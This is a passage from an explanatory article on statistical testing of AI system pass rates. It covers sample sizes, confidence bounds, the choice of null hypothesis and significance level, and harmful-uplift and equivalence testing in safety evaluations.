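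Halving the gap from 20 points to 10 therefore roughly quadruples the number of attempts, because the gap is squared in the denominator and the numerator hardly changes. The next table compares the formula's results with A'Hern's tables, which he calculated from exact binomial probabilities. In each case α is 5% and the threshold is 50%.

| Rate to detect (p₁) | Formula, 80% power | Exact, 80% power | Critical value | Exact, 90% power |
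|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8 | 8 | 7 | 11 |
| 80% | 15 | 18 | 13 | 23 |
| 70% | 37 | 37 | 24 | 53 |
| 60% | 153 | 158 | 90 | 213 |
| 55% | 617 | 618 | 330 | 866 |

The position of the threshold matters as well. The quantity p(1 − p) is 0.25 at a rate of 50% but only 0.09 at 90%, so observed rates vary less near the ends of the scale. Detecting a difference of five points takes 618 attempts if the threshold is 50%, but 179 if the threshold is 90% and the true rate is 95%. (At thresholds so low that the evaluator expects no passes at all, a simpler calculation replaces the formula.)

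The formula can give too few attempts when the sample is small. For p₁ = 80% it gives 15 attempts, but the critical value for 15 attempts is 12, and a system with a true rate of 80% reaches 12 passes only 65% of the time. A'Hern compiled his tables because cancer researchers were relying on the normal approximation. For a benchmark of 5% and a true rate of 20%, the standard method gave 34 patients for 90% power, but the actual power was 84%.

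One remedy is to add a correction for counts being whole numbers. In NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a manager wants a 90% chance of detecting a rise in the defect rate from 10% to 20%. The formula gives 102 items, and adding 1/(p₁ − p₀) raises this to 112. A'Hern's exact figure is 109. But the formula can also overestimate the number needed. In *Some Properties of the Exact and Score Methods for Binomial Proportion*, Krishnamoorthy and Peng find that it gives 183 attempts for detecting 95% against a threshold of 90%, where 179 are enough. They recommend using the formula for a first estimate and then searching with exact probabilities.

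### Why more attempts can give less power

Exact power doesn't rise steadily with the number of attempts, which complicates that search. Here is the test against a threshold of 50% at the 5% level, for a system with a true pass rate of 70%.

| Attempts | Critical value | Failures allowed | Size | Power at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 13 | 4 | 0.025 | 0.389 |
| 18 | 13 | 5 | 0.048 | 0.534 |
| 19 | 14 | 5 | 0.032 | 0.474 |
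| 20 | 15 | 5 | 0.021 | 0.416 |
| 21 | 15 | 6 | 0.039 | 0.551 |
| 22 | 16 | 6 | 0.026 | 0.494 |
| 23 | 16 | 7 | 0.047 | 0.618 |

Going from 18 attempts to 20 lowers the power from 53.4% to 41.6%. In both cases the evaluator rejects if there are at most five failures, so the two extra attempts only give the system more chances to fail. Allowing a sixth failure in 20 attempts would raise the size to 5.77%, above the cap. With 21 attempts, the evaluator can allow six failures and stay within the cap, and the power rises to 55.1%.

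The test loses power because its size is below the cap. An evaluator planning 20 attempts could decide in advance to ignore the last two and reject at 13 or more passes in the first 18. This would give a size of 4.8% and a power of 53.4%, both higher than with the standard rule for 20. But discarding data to detect more seems perverse, and few evaluators would want to defend it, so it is more sensible to plan for 18 or 21 attempts.

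In the SAS example, the airline runs a below-threshold test, so it rejects the null hypothesis when few flights are late. With 119 flights, it can claim an improvement if at most 27 are late, and the power is 80.4%. The limit stays at 27 through 122 flights, by which point the power has fallen to 76.2%. At 123 flights, the limit rises to 28 and the power to 81.2%. The power keeps rising and falling, and drops to 79.4% at 129 flights, but it stays above 80% from 130 to 140 flights, where the SAS plot ends.

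SAS also notes that power peaks at the same numbers of flights whatever the true rate is. The critical value depends only on n, p₀ and α, so power jumps at the same values of n for a true rate of 18%, 20% or 22%. An evaluator can therefore choose a number of attempts where power peaks without knowing the system's true pass rate.

Other tests that depend on counts can behave the same way. A Monte Carlo permutation test repeatedly shuffles the data at random and counts how often the shuffled data look at least as extreme as the real data. *More Permutations Do Not Always Increase Power* (2026) shows that adding shuffles can lower the test's power.

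### Which sample size should the evaluator choose?

There are two reasonable ways to choose the number of attempts, n. Krishnamoorthy and Peng increase n from a small value until the power first reaches the target. They warn that other search methods can return a larger sample than necessary. The manual page for *power oneproportion* in Stata, another statistics package, recommends a rule from Chernick and Liu's 2002 paper on the saw-tooth pattern of power. Their rule chooses the smallest n from which the power stays at or above the target. In Stata's example, a two-sided test of 30% against 50%, the power first reaches 80% at 47 attempts but is below 80% at 48, 50, 51 and 53, so Chernick and Liu's rule gives 54.

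Software packages use different rules to choose the sample size n. binGroup's *Sample Size Iteration for One Parameter Binomial Problem* stops at the first n that reaches the target power. The "conservative" option in gsDesign's *One-Sample Binomial Routines* finds the last n in the user's range that falls short and adds one, so the range must be long enough to include any later dips in power. Lu's *samplesizeOnePropExact* by default requires ten consecutive values of n to reach the target.

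For a threshold of 50% and p₁ = 70%, the smallest adequate number of attempts is 37, which gives a power of 80.7%. The power then falls to 77.4% at 38 attempts and 74.0% at 39. It stays above 80% from 42 attempts onwards, so the stricter rules require five more attempts.

An evaluator who is certain to complete exactly 37 attempts has no reason to run 42, because the power at 38 or 39 doesn't matter. Both stricter rules make more sense when the final number is uncertain, but they only cover larger samples. The more common problem is probably that some attempts crash and leave a smaller sample. If the airline plans for 119 flights but gets data on only 118, its power falls from 80.4% to 75.2%. If it plans for 130 and gets 129, the power is still 79.4%. Evaluators who expect to lose attempts should check the power at the smallest number they might end up with, and recalculate the critical value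 for the number they actually get.

### Trading the significance level against power

Sometimes the number of attempts is fixed, because each one is expensive or there are no more tasks. The evaluator can then increase power only by accepting a higher probability of a type I error. For 20 attempts and a threshold of 50%, these are the choices:

| Reject at | Type I error if p = 0.5 | Power at 60% | Power at 70% | Power at 80% |
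|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 13.2% | 41.6% | 77.2% | 96.8% |
| 14 | 5.8% | 25.0% | 60.8% | 91.3% |
| 15 | 2.1% | 12.6% | 41.6% | 80.4% |
| 16 | 0.6% | 5.1% | 23.8% | 63.0% |

No row has both a type I error probability below 5% and a power of at least 80% at a true rate of 70%. An evaluator who needs both has to run more attempts.

The normal approximation does not avoid this problem. Krishnamoorthy and Peng compared the approximate test with the exact one and found that, for one-sided questions, the two have the same power whenever the approximate test stays within the cap. The approximate test has more power only when its type I error probability exceeds the cap, as it does when the test rejects at 14 passes in 20.

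Lehmann, too, objected that with a large sample a fixed 5% level treats the type I error as the less serious one, as in the earlier comparison of 20 and 100 attempts. His *Significance Level and Power* (1958) suggests choosing among the rows by keeping the two error probabilities in a fixed ratio. If the type II error probability at p₁ must always be nine times the type I error probability, a test should have a power of 55% at α = 5%, 82% at α = 2%, and 91% at α = 1%.

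With 20 attempts and p₁ = 70%, the ratio of type II to type I error probability is 6.8 if the evaluator rejects at 14 passes and 28 if they reject at 15, so 14 is closer to a target ratio of nine to one. With 100 attempts, the same target gives a critical value of 63 passes, where the type I error probability is 0.6% and the type II error probability is 5.3%. A fixed 5% level would put the critical value at 59. A larger sample therefore reduces both error probabilities under Lehmann's rule, while under a fixed level it reduces almost only the type II error probability.

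The ratio of nine is an illustration, and Lehmann did not claim that the rule was logically compelling or right for every occasion. The rule still requires a value for p₁ and a choice of ratio, but an evaluator who follows it has to consider both errors before choosing α. Lehmann and Romano add that the level can reflect earlier beliefs. Someone who firmly believes the null hypothesis will set α very low, because they will want very convincing evidence before giving it up. This also reduces power, as the last row of the table shows.

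### What is a failure to reject worth?

If the system passes fewer than 15 of 20 attempts, the evaluator does not reject the null hypothesis. This result is stronger evidence against a higher true pass rate when the test has more power at that rate.

A system with a true rate of 50% produces this verdict 97.9% of the time, and one with a true rate of 60% produces it 87.4% of the time. The verdict is only 1.12 times as probable at 50% as at 60%, so it gives almost no reason to prefer 50% to 60%. The ratio is 1.7 when 50% is compared with 70%, which is still weak evidence. It is about 87 when 50% is compared with 90%, so the evaluator can be fairly confident that the system does not pass nine times out of ten.

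Even with a power of 80%, one trial in five will miss a treatment that works at the rate p₁, as A'Hern points out. With 158 attempts, a failure to reject is nearly five times as probable at a true rate of 50% as at 60%. Raising the power to 90% takes 213 attempts and increases the ratio to between nine and ten.

A test with too few attempts can't reject the null hypothesis, whatever the result. A system with a true pass rate of 50% passes four attempts out of four 6.25% of the time, so even four passes are not enough to reject at the 5% level. The evaluator could then report that the test found no evidence of a rate above 50%, even if the system always passes. Anyone who wants the null hypothesis to stand can guarantee that result by running so few attempts.

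Lehmann and Romano see little point in running an experiment that has only a small chance of detecting the effect under study. They cite surveys by Cohen (1962) and by Freiman and colleagues (1978) which suggest that many studies have this problem. Small AI evaluations have the same problem.

When a test does not reject, Minitab's *1-Sample % Defective Test* warns that the power might not be sufficient if it is below 80%, and that it is not sufficient if it is below 60%. It also reports how many observations would have given 80% and 90% power. If the user has not specified what difference matters, it reports the differences that the test had an 80% or 90% chance of detecting.

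These calculations need a value of p₁ that comes from outside the data. Calculating power at the observed rate adds no new information. After a failure to reject, the observed number of passes is below the critical value, so the power calculated at the observed rate is always 50% or less. For 12 passes in 20 it is 12.6%. It is more useful to report the power at a rate chosen beforehand. For example, this test had a 99% chance of detecting a true rate of 90%, but only a 42% chance of detecting 70%.

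## Can a confidence interval replace the test?

After 12 passes in 20, the test of a 50% threshold doesn't reject the null hypothesis, but that verdict alone doesn't show which rates are still plausible. A confidence bound gives more information. It is a limit computed from the data that lies on the correct side of the true rate with at least a stated probability. Here the 95% lower bound is 39.4% and the 95% upper bound is 78.3%, so rates well below and well above 50% are still plausible. An evaluator can also use a bound in place of the test, provided it is the right bound.

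### Turning the test into a bound

Suppose the system passes 14 of 20 attempts. The p-value is 0.058 against a threshold of 50%, but only 0.021 against a threshold of 45%, because a system with a lower true rate is less likely to reach 14 passes. So 14 passes are enough to reject 45% at the 5% level, but not 50%. The p-value is exactly 0.05 at a threshold of 49.2%, which is the 95% lower confidence bound.

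In general, after x passes in n attempts, the lower bound L is the rate at which

P(X ≥ x) = Σ C(n, k) · Lᵏ · (1 − L)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = α, for k = x, x + 1, …, n.

The p-value is below α for every threshold below L, equal to α at L, and above α for every threshold above L. An above-threshold test therefore rejects p₀ exactly when L is at least p₀. The upper bound U is the rate at which P(X ≤ x) equals α, and a below-threshold test rejects p₀ when U is at most p₀.

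Statisticians call these the exact or Clopper-Pearson bounds, after the two who published them in 1934. Software can compute L directly as the α quantile of a beta distribution with parameters x and n − x + 1. If every attempt passes, the equation for L simplifies to Lⁿ = α, which gives 86.1% for 20 passes in 20. A similar simplification gives an upper bound when no attempt passes.

A 95% lower bound L lies at or below the true rate at least 95% of the time, because L can exceed the true rate only if a test whose threshold equals the true rate would reject. That rejection would be a type I error, which has probability at most α = 0.05 whatever the true rate is. A reader who cares about a different threshold, such as 45%, can compare it with L without a new test.

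### The two-sided interval

Most software reports a two-sided 95% interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. An evaluator who compares the lower end with the threshold is therefore running a one-sided test at the 2.5% level, often without noticing.

With 18 attempts and a threshold of 50%, the test at the 5% level rejects at 13 or more passes. The one-sided 95% lower bound for 13 passes is 50.2%, which is also above the threshold. But the two-sided 95% interval runs from 46.5% to 90.3%, which includes 50%, so an evaluator who relies on it does not reject until 14 passes. The power at a true rate of 70% then falls from 53.4% to 33.3%. This mistake never raises the type I error rate above the cap, but here it reduces the power by more than a third.

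The remedy is to report the one-sided 95% bound, or a two-sided 90% interval that allows at most 5% error at each end. Some 90% intervals don't meet this condition. *On Small-Sample Confidence Intervals for Parameters in Discrete Distributions* (Agresti and Min, 2001) recommends building the interval from a single two-sided test, because the result is less conservative than combining two one-sided tests at half the level each. A 90% interval built this way limits only the total error to 10%, and most of that could fall at the end that is compared with the threshold.

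### Wald, Wilson and mid-p

The most common interval avoids binomial sums. Writing p̂ for the observed rate, it is

p̂ ± z · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n),

where z is 1.645 for a one-sided 95% bound and 1.96 for a two-sided 95% interval. This is the Wald interval, and it rests on a normal approximation whose standard deviation comes from the observed rate. If every attempt passes, p̂(1 − p̂) is zero and the interval has no width. After 20 passes in 20 the lower bound is 100%, so the evaluator would reject any threshold below that. A system with a true rate of exactly 99% passes all 20 attempts 81.8% of the time. An evaluator testing against 99% would then wrongly announce a higher rate in about four evaluations out of five.

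Wilson's interval, from 1927, instead uses the standard deviation at the threshold, as NIST's approximate test does. Finding the thresholds that this test would only just reject means solving a quadratic equation, and the two solutions are

[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n).

The midpoint lies between the observed rate and 50%, and the width is never zero.

The mid-p correction keeps the exact binomial probabilities but counts only half the probability of the observed result. For an above-threshold test it replaces the p-value with

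P(X > x) + ½ · P(X = x).

With 14 passes in 20 and a threshold of 50%, the mid-p correction lowers the p-value from 0.058 to 0.039. The mid-p lower bound is the threshold at which the corrected p-value equals α.

| Method | 95% lower bound, 14 of 20 | 95% lower bound, 20 of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Clopper-Pearson | 49.2% | 86.1% |
| Mid-p | 51.3% | 89.1% |
| Wilson | 51.6% | 88.1% |
| Wald | 53.1% | 100% |

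With 14 passes, every method except Clopper-Pearson rejects a threshold of 50%. Rejecting at 14 has a type I error probability of 5.77%, so the other three methods exceed the cap.

The excess can be much larger at other thresholds. A mid-p test at the 5% level can never have a type I error probability above 10%, because the corrected p-value is always at least half of the ordinary one. With 100 attempts and a threshold of 0.1%, a single pass is enough to reject, and a system exactly at the threshold produces at least one pass 9.5% of the time. The type I error probability can be higher with Wilson's bound. With 100 attempts and a threshold of 0.2%, Wilson's bound also rejects after one pass, and the type I error probability is 18.1%.

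### Coverage on average

Statisticians usually judge an interval by its coverage, the probability that it contains the true rate. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured coverage by simulation at sample sizes common in language model evaluations. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal approximation behind the Wald interval.) They drew 100 true pass rates uniformly between 0 and 1. For each rate, they generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions) and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate.

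At 100 questions, the nominal 95% Wald interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Wilson's interval performed well even with few questions, as did Bayesian intervals, which express a degree of belief about the rate. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either of these and consider the Clopper-Pearson interval too wide. They also show that on real data from a 20-question tool-use benchmark, some models' Wald intervals had zero width and others extended below 0% or above 100%. All of this assumes that the questions are independent, and related questions need a different model.

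The weakness at 100 questions was known long before language models. Agresti and Coull (1998), in *Approximate is Better than "Exact" for Interval Estimation of Binomial Proportions*, averaged the coverage of nominal 95% intervals over the same uniform spread of true rates:

| Method | 15 attempts | 30 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clopper-Pearson | 98.0% | 97.3% | 96.5% |
| Mid-p | 96.4% | 95.8% | 95.3% |
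| Wilson | 95.3% | 95.2% | 95.1% |
| Wald | 81.9% | 87.5% | 92.2% |

An interval's coverage can be good on average but very poor at particular rates. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated that for a true rate of 0.5%, the Wald interval's coverage rises to 94.5% at 591 attempts and drops to 79.2% at 592. They add that some oscillation is unavoidable with count data unless the method uses a random draw.

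Arawjo (2026) reached similar conclusions for small AI evaluations in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, after simulating twelve pass rates between 2% and 98% with samples of up to 100. Wald's interval had an average coverage of 82.6%, and its lowest coverage in any condition was 16.6%. The corresponding figures were 95.3% and 90.8% for Wilson, and 97.6% and 95.0% for Clopper-Pearson. Wald's lowest coverage is so poor because a system with a true rate of 2% often passes no attempts in a small sample, and the interval then has zero width at 0% and misses the true rate. Arawjo recommends Wilson's interval and advises strongly against bootstrap intervals, which are computed by resampling the observed data and covered the true rate about as badly as Wald's.

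*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) also finds that Wald coverage is consistently too low. The lowest coverage it reports for Wilson is 89%, at 11 attempts and a true pass rate of 95%. But it considers the extra width of Clopper-Pearson intervals a minor drawback and treats the choice among the non-Wald methods as a matter of preference. It favors a simple adjustment from Agresti and Coull, which adds two passes and two failures to the data and then applies the Wald formula.

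These minimum figures overstate the lowest coverage of Wilson's interval. According to Agresti and Coull, its coverage falls to 83.5% with 10 attempts, at true rates of 1.8% and 98.2%. With 100 attempts, the minimum is 83.8%, near 0.2% and 99.8%. More attempts move these dips closer to 0% and 100% without making them shallower. Arawjo's simulation misses the dips because its rates stop at 2% and 98%.

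*Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), a paper on agents that operate a computer, recommends Wilson's interval because its coverage is close to nominal even with three attempts. That does not hold for every pass rate. If the true rate is 6%, an agent passes at least one of three attempts 17% of the time, and Wilson's 95% interval then starts above 6%, so its coverage is at most 83%.

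### Average coverage is a different promise

Agresti and Coull argue that most practitioners think of a confidence level as "average performance" rather than "worst possible performance". This is reasonable for someone who reports intervals for many systems with different true rates. With 20 or more attempts, Wilson's coverage falls below 90% for at most 1% of possible rates, and its intervals are narrower than Clopper-Pearson's. In Arawjo's simulations, Clopper-Pearson intervals were about 10% wider on average. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) derives formulas for how much exact intervals increase the expected length and the required sample size.

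A threshold test, by contrast, caps the probability of a false rejection at one chosen rate, p₀. Good average coverage over all rates from 0 to 100% does not guarantee this cap, because coverage may be poor at p₀. Thresholds for rare failures or very high reliability lie near 0 or 100%, where the Wilson interval's coverage dips.

Coverage also combines errors at both ends of the interval, while a threshold test uses only one end. With 100 attempts and a true rate of 5%, Wilson's two-sided 90% interval has a coverage of 90.0%, but its lower end lies above 5% in 6.3% of samples and its upper end lies below 5% in 3.7%. An above-threshold test based on this interval therefore exceeds the 5% cap on false positives, but the coverage figure doesn't show this because the shortfall at the other end offsets the excess. The imbalance comes from skewness, since at a true rate of 5% the number of passes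 can fall much further above its average than below it. Brown and colleagues note that the error from skewness can be the larger problem for one-sided intervals, although it is secondary for two-sided ones. *Evaluating alternative one-sided coverage intervals for a proportion* (2009) likewise says that one-sided intervals may be harder to construct well for this reason.

Exact bounds are the right choice when other people must rely on a single verdict, especially if the party running the test gains from a rejection. Suppose a developer wants to show that its system passes more than 90% of the time and expects no failures. It needs 29 passes in 29 attempts with exact bounds, 25 in 25 with Wilson's bound, and only 22 in 22 with mid-p. A system with a true rate of exactly 90% would pass all 22 attempts 9.8% of the time. A developer who can choose the number of attempts can pick one at which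 an approximate method is most lenient, but the exact test's false rejection rate never exceeds the significance level, whatever number is chosen.

An organisation can reasonably use mid-p when it runs many tests with varied sample sizes and thresholds and cares about the overall frequency of false rejections. The exact test would then miss more real differences, because its size is usually below the cap. But for a single test, an evaluator who finds 5.77% acceptable can adopt that level openly. A reader who sees only a "95%" Wilson bound of 51.6% for 14 passes in 20 would not know that the false rejection rate exceeds the cap.

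## Which claim should have to be proved?

An evaluator can use 20 attempts to test whether the true rate is above 50%, as in most of the tests so far, or whether it is below 50%. The two tests need different null hypotheses, and the same results may not be enough to show either.

### Two tests on the same 20 attempts

The above-threshold test rejects its null hypothesis at 15 or more passes. The below-threshold test, whose null hypothesis is that the true rate is at least 50%, rejects at 5 or fewer. Both tests have a size of 2.07%. With 6 to 14 passes, neither test rejects its null hypothesis.

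| True pass rate | 15 or more: shown to be above 50% | 6 to 14: neither shown | 5 or fewer: shown to be below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.004% | 58.4% | 41.6% |
| 40% | 0.2% | 87.3% | 12.6% |
| 50% | 2.1% | 95.9% | 2.1% |
| 60% | 12.6% | 87.3% | 0.2% |
| 70% | 41.6% | 58.4% | 0.004% |

The cutoffs are the same as in the two-sided rule, but the evaluator now also concludes whether the true rate is above or below 50%. Unless the true rate is exactly 50%, one of these two claims is true, so the probability of making a false claim when running both tests is still at most 2.07%.

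Any result from 0 to 14 passes in 20 is "not shown to exceed the threshold", but only results from 0 to 5 are "shown to be below the threshold". If an evaluator confuses the two, a system with a true rate of 70% will be reported as below the threshold in 58% of evaluations. This could happen even with 14 passes, when the p-value of the below-threshold test is 0.98.

This mistake is common outside AI. The European Environment Agency warns that people often call a study "negative" when it finds no statistically significant hazard, and then misread it as evidence that there is no hazard. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, discusses an influential study of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, which gave each dose to 50 female rats. At the lowest dose, the rats did not have significantly more liver tumours than the control group, and some scientists took this as a sign that low doses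 are safe. But if the dose caused cancer in an extra 1% of rats, a group of 50 would have only half an extra case on average, so the apparent safe dose may only reflect the size of the study.

The theory never required this reading. Neyman and Pearson's 1933 paper describes a test as a rule for rejecting a hypothesis in some cases and "accepting it or remaining in doubt" in all others.

### Which mistake is worse?

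Whoever decides whether to release a system must do so soon, even if the test results leave them in doubt. After 10 passes in 20 trials, the choice of null hypothesis usually determines whether they release it.

The standard advice is to make the worse mistake the type I error, because the test limits the probability of that error however few attempts there are. The evaluator should therefore decide which false conclusion would do more damage and take the opposite claim as the null hypothesis.

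*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) describes a decision maker who worries that an AI system could help software developers with no security training attack the power plant or similar site where they work from inside. The threshold is a 10% success rate at writing code that spreads through the network and causes damage. If the evaluation misses this capability, the decision maker may release a dangerous system. If the evaluation is too strict, it may lead to unnecessary restrictions and make people trust it less when a real risk appears. If the decision maker thinks that missing the capability is the worse mistake, the null hypothesis should be that the true rate is at least 10%, and releasing the system should require evidence that the rate is lower.

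Suppose a developer claims that its system handles more than 90% of customer requests correctly. Relying on a system that can't do the job is probably the worse mistake, so the null hypothesis should be that the true rate is at most 90%. The inequality is reversed because a pass is now the desired result. In both cases, though, the party that wants to deploy the system has to prove its claim.

The rule sometimes puts the burden on the regulator instead of the developer. If a regulator wants to fine a company because its system exceeded a legal limit, many people would think it worse to punish an innocent company than to let a guilty one off. On that view, the regulator should have to show that the rate is above the limit. The same data could therefore, without inconsistency, be too weak to justify either releasing the system or fining the company.

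### Who gains from a small sample?

Running too few attempts makes a false null hypothesis harder to reject, so the choice of null hypothesis determines who benefits from a small sample. For example, a system might have a true pass rate of 70% on a dangerous capability with a threshold of 50%.

If the evaluator has to prove that the system is dangerous, the test fails to do so 83% of the time with five attempts, 58% with 20, and less than 1% with 100. A developer that runs its own evaluation therefore has a reason to use few attempts.

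If the developer has to prove safety, five attempts clear the system only if all five fail, which happens 0.2% of the time. The developer gains nothing by running so few. A harmless system with a true rate of 30% would be cleared only 17% of the time with five attempts, but 42% of the time with 20 and 99% of the time with 100. The developer of a harmless system now has a reason to pay for more attempts. (Someone who wants to keep the system off the market has the opposite incentive, so it matters who chooses the number of attempts here too.)

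American water regulators have tried this reversal. Sewage works and factories test their waste water by exposing small organisms to it. In the traditional analysis, as EPA (2024) explains in a training module, the null hypothesis is that the waste water is not toxic. A plant with toxic water was therefore less likely to fail if it tested imprecisely. EPA's *NPDES Test of Significant Toxicity Implementation Document* (2010) swaps the hypotheses. It calls α the false negative rate, because a type I error now means passing toxic water, and recommends values of α separately for different test methods.

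The conference paper *EPA's New Test for Significant Toxicity (TST) Increases the Risk* objects that the new test presumes every sample toxic until proven otherwise, and so increases the risk that plants fail wrongly. This risk is real and can be large with small samples, but a plant can reduce it by testing more precisely. Under the old null hypothesis, imprecise tests endangered the people and wildlife downstream, who had no way to make the plant run better tests.

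### Is the choice of α a value judgement?

If the null hypothesis and α depend on which mistakes are worse, an evaluator can't choose them on statistical grounds alone. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that this holds for science in general. Evidence never fully verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want much more confidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Rudner thought that scientists using statistics make this judgement when they choose a significance level. He quotes Neyman's 1950 textbook, where Neyman calls the question of which error is more important to avoid "a subjective matter".

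Philosophers now call this the argument from inductive risk. Carl Hempel introduced the term "inductive risk" in 1965 for the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis.

One reply is that scientists can report how probable a hypothesis is, without accepting or rejecting it, and leave the decision to others. Rudner answered that a scientist who reports a probability of p has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is p, and so still has to make a value judgement.

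Jeffrey (1956) disagreed in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, using the example of the hypothesis that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. The evidence might be good enough to vaccinate pet monkeys but not children, so a scientist who accepts or rejects the hypothesis once and for all must get one of these decisions wrong. Using the strictest standard everywhere would be too strict for the monkeys. Jeffrey concluded that scientists should provide probabilities and let the doctor and the vet each decide. He replied to Rudner's answer by saying that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either. But he admitted that his view had serious difficulties, including that it needs a satisfactory theory of how probable the evidence makes a hypothesis, and that textbooks state physical laws without probabilities.

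Jeffrey's example also applies to AI evaluations. Evidence that would justify giving a system to 50 vetted testers might not justify giving it to the public. An evaluator who reports only "reject at 5%" gives enough information for at most one of these decisions. With a p-value or a confidence bound, readers can apply other standards too, but neither is the probability that Jeffrey wanted, which would also require a prior probability.

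Later defenders of Rudner argue that reporting evidence in this way doesn't remove the scientist's value judgements. Douglas points out that scientists make many of these judgements before they have any evidence to report. Pathologists examined the tumour slides from the dioxin study three times and got different counts. In the third examination, seven experts settled disagreements by majority vote. The more borderline slides pathologists call cancerous, the more dangerous dioxin looks. Policymakers see only the final count, so they can't weigh the risk of misclassification. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, accepts that critics were right to fault Rudner's argument, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers.

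Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025), in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, reject the argument as a claim about science in general. They say a significance level governs only whether scientists accept a single piece of evidence, and a scientific claim should not be accepted until several methods support it. They also think letting social values set the standard would make scientific consensus harder to reach, because people have no shared way to settle disagreements about those values.

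This is a reasonable worry about whether smoking causes cancer, where research can continue for decades. It applies less to a threshold test that decides whether a company may release a system next month. Uygun Tunç and Tunç themselves separate scientific judgements from practical decisions, and Jeffrey acknowledged that in industrial quality control the context usually makes clear which action depends on the result. An evaluation that decides a release is much closer to quality control than to physics. Someone has to weigh the two mistakes, and an evaluator who uses 5% out of habit sets a trade-off between them without considering how serious each one is.

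### How unequal costs change α

Jeffrey describes a standard way to choose between actions: multiply the value of each outcome by its probability, add up the results, and choose the action with the highest total. We can use the same method to choose a critical value.

Suppose a system's true pass rate on a dangerous task is either 50%, which would make it dangerous, or 30%, which would make it harmless. Before the test, the evaluator considers the two equally likely. The null hypothesis is that the system is dangerous, and the evaluator will clear it if it passes few enough of 20 attempts. Holding back a harmless system is a loss of 1 unit. Clearing a dangerous one is a loss of 20 units in one scenario and 2 in another.

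If the evaluator clears the system at 4 or fewer passes, the probability of clearing a dangerous system is 0.59% and the probability of holding back a harmless one is 76.2%. With costs of 20 and 1, the expected loss is

0.5 × 20 × 0.0059 + 0.5 × 1 × 0.762 ≈ 0.440.

The same calculation for other cutoffs gives this table.

| Clear the system at | Type I error: clears a dangerous system | Type II error: holds back a harmless system | Expected loss, costs 20 and 1 | Expected loss, costs 2 and 1 |
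|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 0.1% | 89.3% | 0.459 | 0.448 |
| 4 or fewer | 0.6% | 76.2% | 0.440 | 0.387 |
| 5 or fewer | 2.1% | 58.4% | 0.499 | 0.313 |
| 6 or fewer | 5.8% | 39.2% | 0.773 | 0.254 |
| 7 or fewer | 13.2% | 22.8% | 1.430 | 0.245 |
| 8 or fewer | 25.2% | 11.3% | 2.574 | 0.308 |

A 5% level gives a cutoff of 5 in both scenarios, which is wrong in both. The best cutoff is 4 (an α of, say, 1%) with losses of 20 and 1, and 7 (an α of, say, 15%) with losses of 2 and 1.

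In the first scenario, the test is hardly worth running at the 5% level. An evaluator who never clears a system has an expected loss of 0.500, because half the systems are harmless and holding back each of those adds a loss of 1 unit. Testing at the 5% level reduces the expected loss only to 0.499.

The best cutoff also depends on how likely the evaluator thought it was, at the outset, that the system was dangerous. If that probability were only 20%, the best cutoff for costs of 20 and 1 would be 6 passes, with a type I error probability of 5.8%. Two evaluators who agree about the costs could therefore still disagree about α. Fixing a cap on α in advance avoids that dispute, but whoever fixes it should do a calculation like this one, if only to see what their choice implies.

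### A proposal for measuring harmful uplift

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, apply this reasoning to studies with human participants. They measure how much an AI system increases people's ability to cause harm beyond what search engines and other existing tools allow. The uplift ratio U is people's performance with AI divided by their performance without it, so a ratio of 1 means that the AI makes no difference.

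They argue that missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm, so safety researchers should reverse the usual priorities of behavioural science. They recommend that a study have at least 95% power at α = 0.05 to detect the smallest uplift that would be a safety concern, such as U ≥ 5. They also recommend lenient corrections for multiple tests, since strict ones can hide real risks, and reporting the uncorrected p-values as well.

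Few studies seem to come close. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations, four of them with no reported sample size. Others had 8, 10 or 25 participants per condition and found no significant uplift.

The number of participants this standard requires depends heavily on the smallest uplift of concern. Suppose 10% of people can complete a task without AI. An uplift of 5 would raise this to 50%, and a one-sided test comparing two groups would need about 26 people per group, using a normal approximation. If an uplift of 2 is a concern, the number rises to about 270 per group. The ratio can also be misleading for easier tasks. If 25% of people succeed without AI, uplift can't exceed 4 even if everyone succeeds with it, so the model could never reach a threshold of 5.

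The proposal doesn't fully reverse the usual priorities either. With 80% power and α = 0.05, a study is four times as likely to miss the effect it was designed to detect as to produce a false alarm when there is no effect. Raising the power to 95% makes the two errors equally likely. If missing a dangerous model is the worse mistake, it should be the less likely of the two.

### Equivalence tests

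Vaccaro and colleagues also say that when a study finds no significant uplift, researchers should run an equivalence test, such as two one-sided tests (TOST), rather than report "no significant difference" as if it showed safety.

To run TOST, the researcher chooses a range of values that are close enough to count as equivalent. The null hypothesis is that the true value lies outside this range. The researcher tests separately whether the value is above the lower end and whether it is below the upper end, and claims equivalence only if both tests reject their null hypotheses. Each test can use the full α of 5%, because if the true value lies beyond one end, a false claim of equivalence requires a type I error in the test for that end.

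Suppose an evaluator wants to show that a pass rate is within 10 points of 50%. With 20 attempts, the evaluator needs at least 13 passes to show that the rate is above 40%, and at most 7 to show that it is below 60%. No result satisfies both, so 20 attempts cannot establish equivalence. With 100 attempts, the evaluator needs 49 to 51 passes. A system with a true rate of 50% gets such a result only 24% of the time.

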